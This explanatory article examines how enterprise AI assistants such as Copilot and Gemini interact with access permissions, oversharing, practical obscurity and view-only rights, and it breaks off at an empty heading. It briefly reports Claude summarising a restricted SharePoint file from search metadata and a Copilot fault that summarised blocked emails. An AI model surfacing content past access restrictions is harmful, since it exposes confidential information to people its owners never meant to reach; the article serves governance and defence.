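# How AI assistants change what existing access permissions mean

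## What a permission says and what it leaves unsaid

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who can do what with an organisation's files, records and messages. *Assessment of Access Control Systems* (Hu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 2006), a report for the US standards agency NIST, defines it as "determining the allowed activities of legitimate users" and checking every attempt those users make to access something in the system. The report adds that a business could equally describe the goal as sharing, because fine control over who sees what lets an organisation share material it would otherwise lock away.

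Many organisations now connect a language model to their files, mail and chats so that employees can ask questions about the whole collection in ordinary language. The assistant normally works within its user's existing permissions, and nobody has to rewrite them. But the people who set those permissions mostly pictured a colleague who would open a document and read it. An assistant can search, reword and combine everything that colleague may open, so an unchanged permission can allow more than the person who set it intended.

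The subject throughout is ordinary, authorised use, in which an employee asks a reasonable question and the assistant draws only on material the employee may open. Outsiders can also attack an assistant by planting instructions in an email or document it will process, but that is a separate problem. Tallam (2026) argues in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* that solving it completely would still not settle who may see what.

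### Subjects, objects and actions

An access rule has a subject, an object and an operation. The subject is whoever makes the request, the object is what holds the information, such as a file, a database record or a mailbox, and the operation is what the subject wants to do with the object. A permission is a recorded rule that lets a named person or group carry out one operation on one object. Reading a ledger and editing it therefore take two permissions, and so does reading two ledgers. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a bank teller may post debits and credits to customer records, while an accountant may post them to the general ledger.

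An organisation could write all its permissions into one table, with a row for every subject, a column for every object and the allowed operations in the cells. Most cells would be empty, so real systems store the table in pieces. The most familiar piece is the access list, a single column stored with one file that lists everyone who can use that file and how. It doesn't list the other files those people can open.

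Organisations differ in who fills in the list. Under discretionary access control, the owner of a file does, as in the file sharing most people know from office software. Hu and colleagues call this arrangement inherently weak. If Ann lets Bob read a file, no rule restricts what he then does with the information. He can copy it into a file of his own and share that one with anybody, without Ann's knowledge.

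Larger organisations often grant access by role. A hospital can let doctors order laboratory tests but let researchers only gather anonymous clinical data. When somebody changes jobs, an administrator changes their role instead of editing the permissions on each file. Armed forces use clearance levels. A central authority assigns a level to each document and each person, and a document's owner cannot change either. Someone cleared for Secret cannot read a Top Secret file ("no read up") and cannot write into a Confidential one ("no write down"), since that could reveal secrets to people with less clearance. Even under these rules, a reader can deduce a higher-level secret by combining lower-level items, as Hu and colleagues described in 2006.

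A newer method grants access by attributes instead of names and roles. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a rule that lets all nurse practitioners in the cardiology department view the records of heart patients. Nobody has to edit the rule to cover a nurse practitioner who joins the department next year. Such a rule can also depend on circumstances such as the time of day or the user's location.

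### The rule someone intended and the setting a system enforces

All these schemes separate a policy from a mechanism. The policy is what somebody in the organisation wants, usually stated in plain words. The mechanism is the list, role or label that software can check. In 2006 Hu and colleagues described a "rather wide gap in abstraction" between the two. A 2014 guide by Hu and colleagues explains more concretely why the gap persists: policies in natural language may depend on competence, conflicts of interest or need-to-know (a person gets information only if their task requires it), and they can be too ambiguous to encode.

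Suppose a director decides that only people working on a merger should see certain figures, and an administrator turns this into a list of eleven names, which is correct that day. A month later, two of the eleven have moved to other work, but the software still opens the file for them because the setting never included the condition that they work on the merger. The 2014 guide describes this as normal for access lists. The owner weighs the circumstances once, when adding a person, and that decision stands until somebody tells the owner to review it, so people accumulate access if nobody does.

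"She is allowed to read this" can mean that the software will open the file for her, or that the owner would agree to her reading it. Access control tests the first. When only people read the files, the difference often had no consequences, for reasons that had little to do with the access settings.

### How an assistant gets from a question to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, software indexes the organisation's content by converting each item into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Microsoft researchers, describes an email assistant that indexes subject lines, message bodies and attachments this way. Unlike with keyword search, the user does not need the right word. In Microsoft's example, when someone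 looks for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work, the search also includes words such as "elated" and "amazed". The organisation-wide index for Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, covers the text-based files in SharePoint, the company's system of shared document libraries. Administrators can exclude a SharePoint site from the index, but they cannot turn semantic indexing off.

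When an employee types a question, the system converts it into the same kind of numbers and retrieves the items whose numbers are closest. It searches under the employee's own identity, just as programs have long inherited the identity of whoever starts them. The search can cover emails, files, chats, meetings and projects, according to Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?*, which uses the word "grounding" for connecting an answer to such material. The range of material can also grow without any change in permissions. Microsoft notified administrators that from late May 2026 Copilot would, by default, begin to draw on posts in private communities and on private events for users who already had access to them.

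Next, permission filtering removes any results the user is not allowed to open. *Permit* (2026), a paper on access control inside language models, describes this filtering and the removal of sensitive fields from the finished answer as common ways to control access in such systems. Microsoft commits that if a user has no access to some data, Copilot will not return it and the model will not use it.

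Assistants differ in when they check permissions. Microsoft lets other developers' assistants query the Copilot index through a service that filters results when a question is asked. A company that builds its own assistant may instead copy each document and its access list into a separate index, then filter results by the copied list. That list can be out of date. If an owner withdraws someone's access on Monday and the list isn't copied again until Thursday, the assistant can keep using the file to answer that person's questions until Thursday.

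The filter seems to stop assistants from reading files that the user cannot open. Microsoft's white paper *Security risks for customers using other AI tools* reports tests from 18 May 2026 in which the company asked Copilot and the business versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to summarise such a file in SharePoint. None of the four had access to it. Microsoft sells Copilot and wrote the paper to steer customers away from the other three, so its finding that all four performed equally here is fairly believable. But filtering a document does not help much if the assistant can still read its description, as happened in one odd case. An administrator had limited a site to certain groups, and the user was outside them. Claude reported that it had found the file and gave a high-level summary from search metadata, the descriptive details that a search system keeps about a file.

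The passages that pass the filter then go to the model. In the design that Bhatt and colleagues describe, the system places them before the user's question, and the model answers from the combined text. Five passages from five documents, each with its own access list, become a single input, and those lists do not limit how the model may relate one passage to another.

The software may process the answer further before showing it. Microsoft says that in Copilot this can include more lookups in the organisation's data and security, compliance and privacy reviews. The employee then gets a few paragraphs, sometimes with links to the source files. Those paragraphs are derived information, meaning anything an assistant produces from source content. The source owners set permissions on the sources, but none of them has seen this text.

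### Four assumptions nobody wrote down

The first assumption was that finding things takes effort. To read a file, a person had to know or suspect that it existed, work out where it was and think it worth the trouble. An owner who opened a library to forty colleagues could reasonably expect only two or three of them ever to look inside. This is why oversharing, where content is open to more people than its owner intended, could go unnoticed for years. The 2014 guide lists "discovering" an object as a separate operation from reading or editing it, but everyday sharing settings tend to grant discovery and access together. Microsoft now sells a control, Restricted Content Discovery, that separates them. An administrator can use it to hide a site from Copilot and organisation-wide search, while everyone who already had access can still visit the site and open its files.

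Permissions were also written on the assumption that the reader is a person. The 2014 guide says the subject of an access rule is "most often assumed to be a human", though a service or an application can also fill the role, and that a computer must always act on behalf of a person or organisation with the authority for what it does. By that definition, an assistant acting for an employee who has access breaks no rule. But it does change everything else the owner was relying on. A human colleague reads slowly, forgets most of what they read, and has some idea of what the sender would rather not see repeated. Tallam, who works at an enterprise AI company and writes about systems of several cooperating AI agents, also lists human users among the assumptions that the classical models share, along with resources that do not change, decisions made at the moment of access, and clear boundaries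 of trust.

A third assumption was that people read documents one at a time. It shows in the form of the access decision itself, which Tallam writes as a function:

auth(*s*, *r*, *t*) → allow or deny

Here *s* is the subject, *r* the resource and *t* the time. The function has no input for what *s* has already read or is about to read alongside *r*. An assistant that needs six documents for an answer gets six separate decisions, each of which may be correct, but no decision about the six together. Designers anticipated this problem in at least one trade. Under the Chinese Wall policy, which Brewer and Nash devised for consultants in finance, a consultant who has read one bank's secrets can no longer open those of a competing bank. Enforcing that rule requires a record of what each consultant has read. Hu and colleagues observed in 2006 that no standard mechanism supported such history-based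 rules, and that the Chinese Wall was easy to describe but harder to build. Most organisations could do without it, since few employees had the time to collect scattered documents and compare them.

The last assumption was that whatever leaves a document is a recognisable copy of it. Ann worried that Bob would copy her file, and a good deal of later security software looks for copies. A data loss prevention (DLP) rule, for instance, blocks certain handling of content that matches a pattern, such as a card number, or that carries a particular label. Bhatt and colleagues point out that such rules cannot detect whether a model's answer derives from material that the person asking has no right to see. They were writing about models that a company has trained further on its own documents, and they warn that these models can disclose sensitive content in paraphrase as well as word for word. A pattern-matching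 rule should have much the same trouble with an assistant that rewords a retrieved passage, because the new sentence may contain nothing that matches. People who had read a contract could always paraphrase it too, but they did so from memory, a little at a time, and usually knew that they were passing on something from it.

### Dana's six items

An invented case makes it easier to compare one kind of permission with another. Dana is an analyst at a manufacturing company that has just given its staff an assistant. She has broken no rules and is not looking for secrets. Among the many things within her reach are these:

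| | What Dana can reach | What the owner meant |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | A board pack, in a library that the company secretary opened to her group three years ago | The group should fetch some figures for that year's budget |
| (b) | A supplier contract, view-only | Colleagues can check the terms on screen, and the text stays where it is |
| (c) | An email to her and five others, labelled "Confidential" | The six should read it and keep it among themselves |
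| (d) | A report on a complaint, with the complainant's name removed | Readers should learn what happened without learning who complained |
| (e) | A pay survey that she may see only as averages | Readers can compare departments without learning anyone's salary |
| (f) | A lease notice, a hiring freeze and a travel plan, which together reveal that a site will close | Each notice should reach the people who have to act on it, and the closure should stay with the directors |

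Some settings capture more of the original intention than others. For the board pack, the system stores the name of a group and its right to read, but not the budget, which was the whole reason for opening the library. The contract's settings can come closer to what was intended, because software can treat reading a file and copying text out of it as separate usage rights, which are permissions attached to the file itself. The label on the email is a tag that other controls can act on if somebody has configured them to, but the sender meant it mainly for the six recipients and trusted them to understand it.

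Permissions do little to protect the name in the complaint report. Someone in human resources deleted it and then shared the file in the ordinary way, so the protection comes from the deletion. For the pay survey, Dana may have the averages but not the individual salaries behind them.

The last row combines notices from the property manager, the head of recruitment and the travel desk. Each of them chose a sensible audience for a routine notice and would choose the same one again. The directors kept their closure plan in a folder that Dana cannot open, but nobody has set a permission on the combination of the three notices because nobody owns it.

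## Permission to open and the ability to find

Dana has had access to the board pack for three years because her group is still on the library's access list. She has never seen it and thinks she can't read board papers.

The phrase "has access" covers three facts about Dana and the pack. She is allowed to open it, so a link would work if somebody sent her one. She may or may not know that it exists. Finding it also takes effort, which she may not think is worthwhile. The access list records only her permission to open it. An assistant doesn't change that permission, but it reduces the effort to typing one question. Dana doesn't need to know that the pack exists, because the assistant searches by the meaning of her question.

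### What companies report

The board pack is overshared. *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents* (Minasyan, 2025), written for Microsoft, defines internal oversharing a little more broadly, as employees having access to more information than their roles require. By that definition, a file can be overshared even if its owner wanted the whole company to have it. The paper attributes most oversharing to configuration, such as a site whose privacy setting admits everyone in the organisation, or a folder whose permissions no longer match those of the site around it. Microsoft's guidance for SharePoint administrators adds that people save files without checking who else can open the folder, and that some prefer sharing with a large group to sharing with individuals. It also warns that Copilot uses broadly shared files "that the user is unaware of", and that users may therefore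 think Copilot exposed them.

On 1 December 2026 the co-founder of a technology advisory firm posted a TikTok sketch in which an employee called Brenda asks Copilot to help write her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a file named "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around her job ending in February. The sketch is fictional, but John (2026) reports in the Fortune article *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that security researchers already see such cases. He quotes Michael Bargury of the start-up Zenity, who has seen "many cases" of AI agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it. Bargury's account makes the problem plausible, but he gives no count and names no company, and Zenity sells software for policing AI agents.

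Most of the available numbers come from surveys paid for by companies that sell tools for managing Microsoft 365. The most striking figure is in CoreView's *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* (2026), a press release that also promotes the firm's product for cleaning up SharePoint. Of the 279 IT, security or infrastructure decision-makers surveyed, 86% were in the United States and 66% said their organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot because it might expose confidential SharePoint data. The release also states that 73% are concerned that AI is already surfacing sensitive information internally. Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, instead reports the 73% as the share of delaying organisations that gave such exposure as their reason. Under either reading, the survey measured concern about leaks rather than actual leaks.

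Syskit, which sells governance software, commissioned a survey on what companies had done about the risk. Between May and July 2026, the polling firm Censuswide questioned 327 IT and security decision-makers at American and British organisations with at least 500 employees. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 76% of the organisations had deployed or piloted an AI tool on their Microsoft 365 data, but only 43% of respondents had completed a thorough review of permissions and oversharing first. It also reports that 41% leave SharePoint sites open to all staff without restrictions.

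Syskit's *State of M365 governance report 2026* (2026) presents two more results as evidence of misplaced confidence. 91% of respondents were confident that AI would surface only content users are authorised to see, yet 58% admitted that departments could open confidential content they should not see. These answers are compatible because permission filtering can work perfectly while the permissions behind it are wrong. The assistant will then show confidential content to people who are technically authorised to see it.

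A third vendor, ShareGate, comes closest to counting actual exposures. The research firm Centiment ran its survey in March 2026 across seven countries, according to IT Brief New Zealand. HRD's *AI governance gap exposes sensitive Microsoft 365 data* reports that 29% of more than 850 IT and security leaders said AI tools had already surfaced sensitive internal data that should have been out of reach, and another 8% didn't know. That figure counts an organisation once, however many files surfaced. In the same survey, 93% had fully or partly deployed Copilot, which is hard to reconcile with CoreView's two-thirds. Some companies may have delayed and then gone ahead, and the samples differ, but the CoreView figure is a poor guide to how many companies are not using Copilot.

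ShareGate added that in most cases nobody had broken any rules, since the permissions already existed and Copilot followed them. Some people find this reassuring.

### The argument that nothing has changed

The reassuring argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The assistant retrieves only files that its user may open.
2. The user could already read any file that she may open.
3. How secret a file is depends on who could read it.
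4. So the assistant leaves every file as secret as it was before.

The first premise mostly holds. In February 2026, Microsoft acknowledged a fault that let Copilot summarise emails that a rule should have blocked, but even those were users' own sent mail and drafts.

The argument is flawed because it uses "could" in two senses. In the second premise, "could" means that the software would have opened the file. The third premise is plausible only if "could" means that there was a realistic prospect of someone opening the file, because a file that nobody will ever come across is, for practical purposes, secret.

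Some invented numbers show how far apart the two meanings can be. Suppose Dana may open 200,000 files, of which 20 are sensitive, and she opens 30 files a day at random. The number of sensitive files she should expect to find each day is

30 × 20 / 200,000 = 0.003

or about one every 333 working days. For the board pack alone it is 0.00015 a day, which at 250 working days a year means a wait of roughly 27 years. Now suppose she asks the assistant how much the company plans to spend on new machinery, and suppose there is only a one in ten chance that the search ranks a passage from one of the 20 sensitive files high enough to use. That single question is worth 33 days of opening files at random.

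The rarity of sensitive files also stops protecting them. If the company adds another 200,000 harmless files, Dana's daily chance of coming across something sensitive falls by half, but the assistant's chance barely changes unless the new files answer her question better. Board papers tend to be good sources on company spending, so the assistant is more likely to use the pack than most of the files around it.

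People don't open files at random. Dana goes where her work takes her, so she would probably come across a distant library even less often than the calculation suggests. A nosy colleague who typed "salary" into the ordinary search box would be much more likely to find the pack. The effort of finding the pack therefore protected it well against accidental discovery, but less well against curiosity. The assistant removes the protection against accidents, as in Brenda's story, where she wanted help with her goals and wasn't looking for anything.

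### Were the permissions wrong all along?

Defenders of the assistant make a better argument when they concede that exposure has gone up but blame the permissions. Petri's *Copilot Didn't Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did*, an article for IT administrators, describes a finance analyst who had always been able to open a spreadsheet of payroll bonuses but never looked for it. When she asks Copilot to summarise compensation trends, the bonuses appear. Petri sees this as a failure of data management that Copilot made impossible to ignore. Administrators had a similar argument about Delve, an earlier Microsoft tool that was good at finding documents. *How SharePoint Online Restricted Content Discovery Works* (2025), from Office 365 for IT Pros, a website for Microsoft 365 administrators, says that "Delve was never the problem" and blames careless permissions, usually set for a whole SharePoint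 site.

This argument has considerable merit. Anyone in Dana's group with a grudge and a week to spend searching could have found the board pack at any time in the past three years. The effort required to find it was a safeguard that nobody had chosen or tested, and it was more likely to stop busy employees who meant no harm than the persistent few who might. If the assistant exposes the mistake, the company secretary can correct it, which will make the pack safer than before.

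But the effort needed to find information may still have protected it. Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, a law essay, argues that societies restrain behaviour by placing burdens on it, through law and through other means such as fences. A fence is an explicit structural constraint, because somebody built it for that purpose. A latent structural constraint is a burden that comes from the current state of technology, without anyone having planned it. Surden's example is the personal data in old court files, such as social security numbers. To find them, a person once had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the boxes and search through thousands of pages. Hardly anyone did, so nobody felt the need for a rule against it. Courts later put searchable files on public websites, which removed most of that work.

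Such constraints can work better than rules while they last. The difficulty of searching stopped nearly everyone beforehand, which a law threatening punishment afterwards would not have done. But according to Surden, the protection can vanish abruptly when a new technology makes the activity easy, and policymakers may not notice because no rule has changed.

Two of his points bear on the claim that the permissions were wrong all along. First, a missing rule doesn't show that anybody decided to leave something unprotected, since people rarely write rules against what is already too much trouble to do. The company secretary's setting is no evidence that she was happy for the whole group to read board papers. Second, he compares removing that difficulty to repealing a law. If a statute had protected those court files and legislators had repealed it, everyone would agree that the people named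 in them had lost something. Similarly, if Dana's company had a written rule against browsing libraries unrelated to one's work, and deleted it on the day the assistant arrived, nobody would say that nothing had changed.

Some of the vendors partly agree. Bargury told John that enterprise systems rested on an assumption that enough friction would deter "overly curious humans", although in Surden's terms most of that friction was accidental rather than designed. Petri itself calls obscurity a safety net that Copilot removes. The permissions were wrong in that they didn't match what the owners wanted, but the effort of finding files made up for much of the difference. That mismatch settles who ought to fix the permissions, but the risk is still greater once an assistant reduces the effort.

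### Practical obscurity, and whether it applies to colleagues

American law calls this kind of protection "practical obscurity", a term from the U.S. Supreme Court's *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). The FBI kept "rap sheets", which list a person's arrests, charges and convictions, on more than 24 million people. A CBS journalist and a press-freedom group used the Freedom of Information Act to request the one on Charles Medico, whose family's company allegedly had ties to organised crime. They wanted only matters of public record, and they argued that Medico could have little privacy interest in events that were already public. The government replied that releasing the sheet would destroy its practical obscurity.

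The Court sided with the government. It saw a "vast difference" between records scattered across the country's courthouses and police stations and a computerised summary in one place. It noted that the government had spent money to compile and index the sheets, which would have made no sense if the contents had already been freely available. The same reasoning works against the claim that an assistant changes nothing, because companies pay for assistants to find things their employees could not easily find before.

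As law, the decision hardly applies to an office. The Court was interpreting one exemption in a disclosure statute, and it noted that privacy under that statute is a separate question from privacy under the Constitution or in a lawsuit for damages. The facts also differ, because a rap sheet released under the Act could go to anyone, while Dana's employer chose her, can log what she opens and can discipline her for misusing it. Medico had no say over what records courthouses kept, but a company can quickly change its own permissions, so it has less excuse for relying on obscurity. The people whose salaries or complaints are in the files usually can't change those permissions, so their position is much closer to Medico's.

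The U.S. Supreme Court had already considered insiders in a 1976 case, which the 1989 opinion discusses at length. The Air Force Academy posted summaries of honour-code cases on 40 squadron bulletin boards, usually with the names removed, and told cadets to read them only if necessary. Law students later asked for copies. Contrary to the "nothing has changed" view, the Court found that there was still secrecy to protect, even though every cadet who walked past a board could have read the summaries. It reasoned that many cadets might never have worked out who a summary was about, or might have forgotten, and that the risk of former colleagues now recognising the person was not trivial. It still allowed release, on condition that a judge withhold any summary that deletions could not make safe.

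That case suggests that obscurity can matter more among colleagues than among strangers. The news that a plant manager in Leeds received a final warning means very little to a stranger, but it may affect how the manager and a colleague treat each other for years. So although the ruling gives nobody a legal right to obscurity at work, its reasoning describes fairly well what protected people there.

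### Settings that control finding

Once effort no longer hides a file, a company can take away people's access to it or make it hard to find on purpose. Microsoft sells a control for each. With Restricted Access Control, an administrator names the group that may use a site, and everyone else is locked out whatever their earlier permissions. Restricted Content Discovery only hides the site from search and Copilot. An older option, Restricted SharePoint Search, works the other way round: the administrator lists up to 100 approved sites, and most of what lies outside them drops out of search. For Dana and the board pack, the results would be:

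| Setting | Can Dana open the pack from a link? | Can Copilot find it for her? |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Yes | Yes |
| Restricted Access Control, without Dana's group | No | No |
| Restricted Content Discovery | Yes | No |
| Restricted SharePoint Search, site not on the list | Yes | No, unless she already uses the site or the file |

Restricted Content Discovery turns Surden's accidental obstacle into a deliberate one. It has gaps, and Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* lists several. It doesn't apply to OneDrive, where employees keep their own files, whereas Restricted Access Control covers both SharePoint and OneDrive. Someone already on a hidden site can still search within it, and someone with a hidden document open in Word can still ask Copilot to summarise it. On a site with more than 500,000 items, the change may take over a week to reach search and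 Copilot. These gaps matter a great deal if the aim is to stop a colleague who knows where the pack is, but not much if it is only to stop Dana from stumbling on it.

Until recently, files that a user had just viewed, edited or shared were also an exception, and could still appear in that user's searches and Copilot answers. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that it was closing this exception and removing the Copilot buttons from hidden sites. The effect should be modest, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026), which describes the exception as a corner case. But an employee who works on a hidden site every day can no longer ask Copilot to find the file she edited yesterday, even though she knows about it and has a reason to want it.

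Every control of this kind makes the assistant less useful. Microsoft cautions that overusing Restricted Content Discovery gives Copilot less to draw on and can make answers "inaccurate or incomplete". The setting covers a whole site, so hiding the board pack also hides every harmless file on the same site. Dana might ask for last year's approved budget and get figures from an old draft in another library, because the approved version is on the hidden site. The old friction had the same fault. Surden observes that structural constraints block harmless and even desirable behaviour as well as unwanted behaviour, and he recommends that their replacements be more precise.

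Restricted SharePoint Search was blunter still, because its 100-site limit could exclude most of a large company's sites. Users could still find their own files, sites they visited often and anything colleagues had shared with them directly, and Copilot displayed a message explaining that an administrator had restricted what it could search. Office 365 for IT Pros called the feature "horrible but expedient". According to a later update to *Restricted SharePoint Search Limits Copilot Results* (Berry, 2024), Microsoft has blocked new set-ups since 31 July 2026 and will retire the feature by the end of January 2027. Companies that use it will have to switch to Restricted Content Discovery, with no migration path.

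Restricted Access Control limits the assistant less, since the people who remain on the list can still ask about everything on the site. It causes problems for those who lose access and turn out to need it. For a board pack from three years ago, that probably means a request or two for access a year, so the company secretary should take the group off the list. Doing this across a whole company is harder because somebody has to decide case by case. In CoreView's survey, 63% of organisations put off or limited their access reviews because the reviews take too much time. Petri recommends hiding the obviously sensitive sites first and correcting permissions afterwards. Minasyan likewise suggests that organisations might use Restricted Content Discovery temporarily while they look at the files in more detail.

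For some content, it makes sense to leave the setting on permanently. Suppose Dana's company keeps an archive of past disputes with customers. Any account manager may need to look up an old case, so a review would leave the permission unchanged. But the head of sales might not want every routine question about a customer to bring up a dispute from six years ago. She doesn't mind people reading the archive if they open it on purpose.

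## View-only access when a machine can read aloud

The owner of Dana's supplier contract wants colleagues to find it and check the terms, so hiding the site doesn't help. The owner worries that the text will end up outside the file.

People use "view-only" in a loose and a strict sense. In the loose sense, a viewer can't change a file but may still be able to download it or paste its text elsewhere. In the strict sense, she can read the file on screen but can't copy, print or download it. Google Drive owners can switch off those three actions, which greys out the buttons for viewers (Google, 2020). In Microsoft 365, the author encrypts the file and gives readers only some usage rights. Microsoft defines VIEW as the right to open a document and see its content, and EXTRACT as the right to copy data out of it, including by screen capture. To make a file strictly view-only, the author grants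 VIEW but withholds EXTRACT and the rights to print and export.

### What a ban on copying could do

A customer once reported a security hole to Microsoft because a screen-capture program could copy protected emails. In the column *Windows Confidential*, Microsoft programmer Chen replied that closing this hole would leave others. The reader could photograph the monitor, write the words down, or memorise the gist and tell a friend. Chen called the email protection "a deterrent, not a security boundary", meant to stop people from breaking a rule by accident, for instance by forwarding an email outside the project team. PDF files have the same weakness. According to PDFlib's *Permission Restrictions*, nothing can ensure that a PDF people can view won't be printed, and the makers of PDF software decide whether to honour its restrictions.

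Still, Dana's notes on forty clauses could contain mistakes, and a rival supplier would have less reason to trust them than the original wording. So view-only access did little to stop a determined viewer from passing on a fact. It mainly prevented people from making exact, reusable copies in bulk.

### Is a summary a view or a copy?

Suppose Dana asks her assistant what the contract allows on price rises, and a few lines of text appear in the chat window.

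One can argue that Dana has only viewed the contract, because the answer went only to her and she is allowed to read the whole file. W3C's *ODRL Vocabulary & Expression 2.2*, a standard set of terms for stating what people may do with digital content, defines displaying something as creating a "static and transient rendition" of it. It lists having a text read aloud as a separate action and does not class it as a form of reproduction. If a colleague read the clause to Dana over the phone, few people would say she had copied the contract. A summary contains even less of the original, and view-only access has never stopped people from passing on the gist.

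The argument for calling it a copy depends on what is left afterwards. Words spoken over the phone are gone, but a chat answer is text that Dana can paste into an email. Microsoft's *Usage restriction reference*, an older guide for developers, defined EXTRACT as the right to take content "from a protected format and place it in an unprotected format". By that definition, it doesn't matter how many words the answer shares with the contract, only whether the answer has lost the contract's protection. (The argument is weaker for assistants that carry a source's label over to their answers.)

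The assistant's answer may also be saved. Google's *Ask Gemini in Drive now generally available* (2026) says that this feature of Gemini, Google's assistant, "never copies or replicates your files", and also promotes its saved chat history. These claims are compatible because Gemini doesn't duplicate the file, but whatever it quoted or summarised stays in the chat for the user to revisit.

What Dana ends up with is a better guide to whether the assistant has exceeded view-only access than whether it copied text along the way. The assistant does have to copy text out of the file before the model can process it, but a word processor also loads a file's text into memory to show it on screen. By that standard, nobody could view anything without copying it.

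Suppose the contract lets the supplier raise prices once a year, by at most 4%, after ninety days' written notice. The assistant might give her any of these:

- **A verbatim passage:** the clause itself, word for word.
- **A close paraphrase:** "The supplier can put prices up once a year, by no more than 4%, if it writes ninety days beforehand."
- **A two-line summary of the contract:** "A three-year supply agreement that limits price rises. Either side can leave early after a serious breach."
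- **A yes-or-no answer:** "No", when she asks whether the supplier may raise prices by 6% this year.

The verbatim passage is a copy because it reproduces the exact wording, and Dana could send it to another supplier as evidence of what the company pays for and on what terms.

The paraphrase is harder to classify. It would be poor evidence in a legal dispute, where the exact wording counts, but a rival preparing a bid would learn as much from it as from the clause. The W3C vocabulary uses "derive" for making a new work from an old one, but according to a note, whether a change is big enough to produce something new is "subjective". Since the owner is worried about commercial terms getting out, the paraphrase seems closer to a copy.

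The summary is roughly what Dana would tell a colleague after reading the contract, so it is closer to viewing the file. The "No" is even closer, because she could have worked it out in a minute with the file open, and it gives her almost nothing to paste.

But this classification covers only one answer at a time. If Dana also asks about 3%, 4% and 5%, and gets "yes", "yes" and "no", she knows that the cap is at least 4% and below 5%, which is most of what she learned from the paraphrase. If she asks for the price cap in each of 200 contracts, she may have a table within minutes. She could always have read all 200 files and made the table herself, but the work made that unlikely. Thousands of short answers can replace the bulk copy that view-only access used to prevent, even though each one is like a glance at the screen.

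### How Microsoft and Google decided

Microsoft treats a summary as a copy. If a sensitivity label encrypts a file, the user needs the EXTRACT right as well as VIEW before Copilot will return text from it. Microsoft says that with VIEW alone, Copilot can link to the file but not summarize it, and the user can't use Copilot in the app while the file is open there. Microsoft applies the same requirement to Copilot Cowork, a newer agent. The list of usage rights in Microsoft's developer documentation now gives "copy/paste, summarize" as examples of extraction.

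Microsoft's *Configure usage rights for Azure Information Protection*, an earlier version of the definitions, describes VIEW and EXTRACT in nearly the same words as today, but Microsoft has since added a sentence to each right on what a language model may do. Authors who set these rights years ago therefore made choices about AI without intending to. An author who granted EXTRACT so that colleagues could quote a paragraph in a report has also allowed Copilot to summarise the file, and one who withheld it to stop people from pasting has also blocked the assistant.

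Google reached a similar result in a different way. According to Google's *What controls Gemini’s access to Workspace data*, if a file's owner shares it with a user but doesn't allow them to download, copy and print it, Gemini cannot access it for that user. Google's *Prevent users from downloading, printing, or copying files* extends this limit on Gemini to restrictions that administrators impose by rule.

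Google's ban can now apply to more files, because the setting that triggers it no longer covers only viewers and commenters. In January, Google's *Prevent the downloading, printing, or copying of files by all users* (2025) announced that administrators could also apply the setting to editors and owners. In July, Google's *Drive IRM Update* (2025) announced that file owners could apply it to editors, who can still copy and paste within the document. Taken literally, Google's rule means that an editor could rewrite a contract but not ask Gemini about it. She might not understand why, because Google's description of the panel where users can check a file's restrictions lists downloading, copying, printing and emailing as disabled but doesn't mention Gemini.

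Neither company distinguishes between the four kinds of answer. Both check the file's settings before the model gets any text, so Dana's "No" requires the same right as a full quotation. This is too strict for the "No", but it is practical because software can reliably check whether a user has a right to a file. Deciding whether a paraphrase is too close to the original would require a judgement about every answer.

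### When the same restriction means something else

Microsoft cautions that applications implement usage rights differently, and advises organisations to test them. Its documentation describes three situations in which Copilot can use text from a file that someone is allowed to read but not copy from.

A file's owner can restrict copying separately from the file's label. Suppose a contract has the label "General", which doesn't encrypt it, and the owner forbids copying through a menu in Word. Copilot Chat can still return the text to anyone with VIEW. According to Microsoft's account of how Copilot checks files, a label that encrypts requires "EXTRACT and VIEW", while a file encrypted without a label requires "EXTRACT or VIEW". So whether "no copying" includes "no summaries" depends on which menu the owner used, although a human reader would face the same restriction either way.

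Another case involves a SharePoint library whose settings forbid copying. SharePoint attaches that restriction to a file only when somebody downloads it. A contract that is still in the library therefore carries no restriction for Copilot to check, and Copilot can summarise it. The setting limits only what people may do with a downloaded copy, though an administrator who chose it probably thought it also covered the file in the library.

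The remaining exception is Microsoft's Edge browser. If Dana opens a protected document or email in a tab, Copilot in Edge can draw on it even though she lacks EXTRACT, unless the company uses a DLP rule there. The usage right restricts what she can do with the file, but the browser has already turned the file into a page. Chen made a similar point about screenshots, since a browser cannot identify which parts of the screen belong to a protected document.

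The scope of the Edge exception depends on the company's settings and on what Copilot can process in the browser. According to Microsoft, when a DLP rule protects a page, the user sees a message that the organisation won't allow access. Microsoft (2025) also announced that Copilot in Edge would answer questions about several open tabs at once, and that this feature would be off by default. In June, Microsoft (2026) still planned to include Microsoft 365 documents in the feature from late August, but the notice's October update mentions only tabs and YouTube videos.

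Google may have a similar gap. Google's *Gemini in Chrome* says that Gemini can use the page a person is viewing, with that person's permission, and that existing data protections apply automatically. But Google also says that the DLP rule administrators use to restrict Gemini's access to Drive files doesn't apply to Gemini in Chrome. That rule is separate from an owner's ban on copying, so Google's guidance doesn't make clear whether such a ban would stop Gemini in Chrome from using a contract that Dana has open.

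In 2025, security testers found that a SharePoint assistant returned text from files set to restricted viewing. Tony Redmond, who writes about Microsoft 365, replied in Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Penetration Test Asks Questions About Copilot Access to SharePoint Online* that sensitivity labels that stop Copilot from extracting text would have prevented this, as would a data loss prevention (DLP) rule for Copilot. He saw "no excuse" for leaving such controls unused. The controls did exist, although he acknowledged that some were recent. But his answer also means that whoever restricted viewing had to set the restriction again in another part of the system before it applied to the assistant.

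### Dana's contract under each setting

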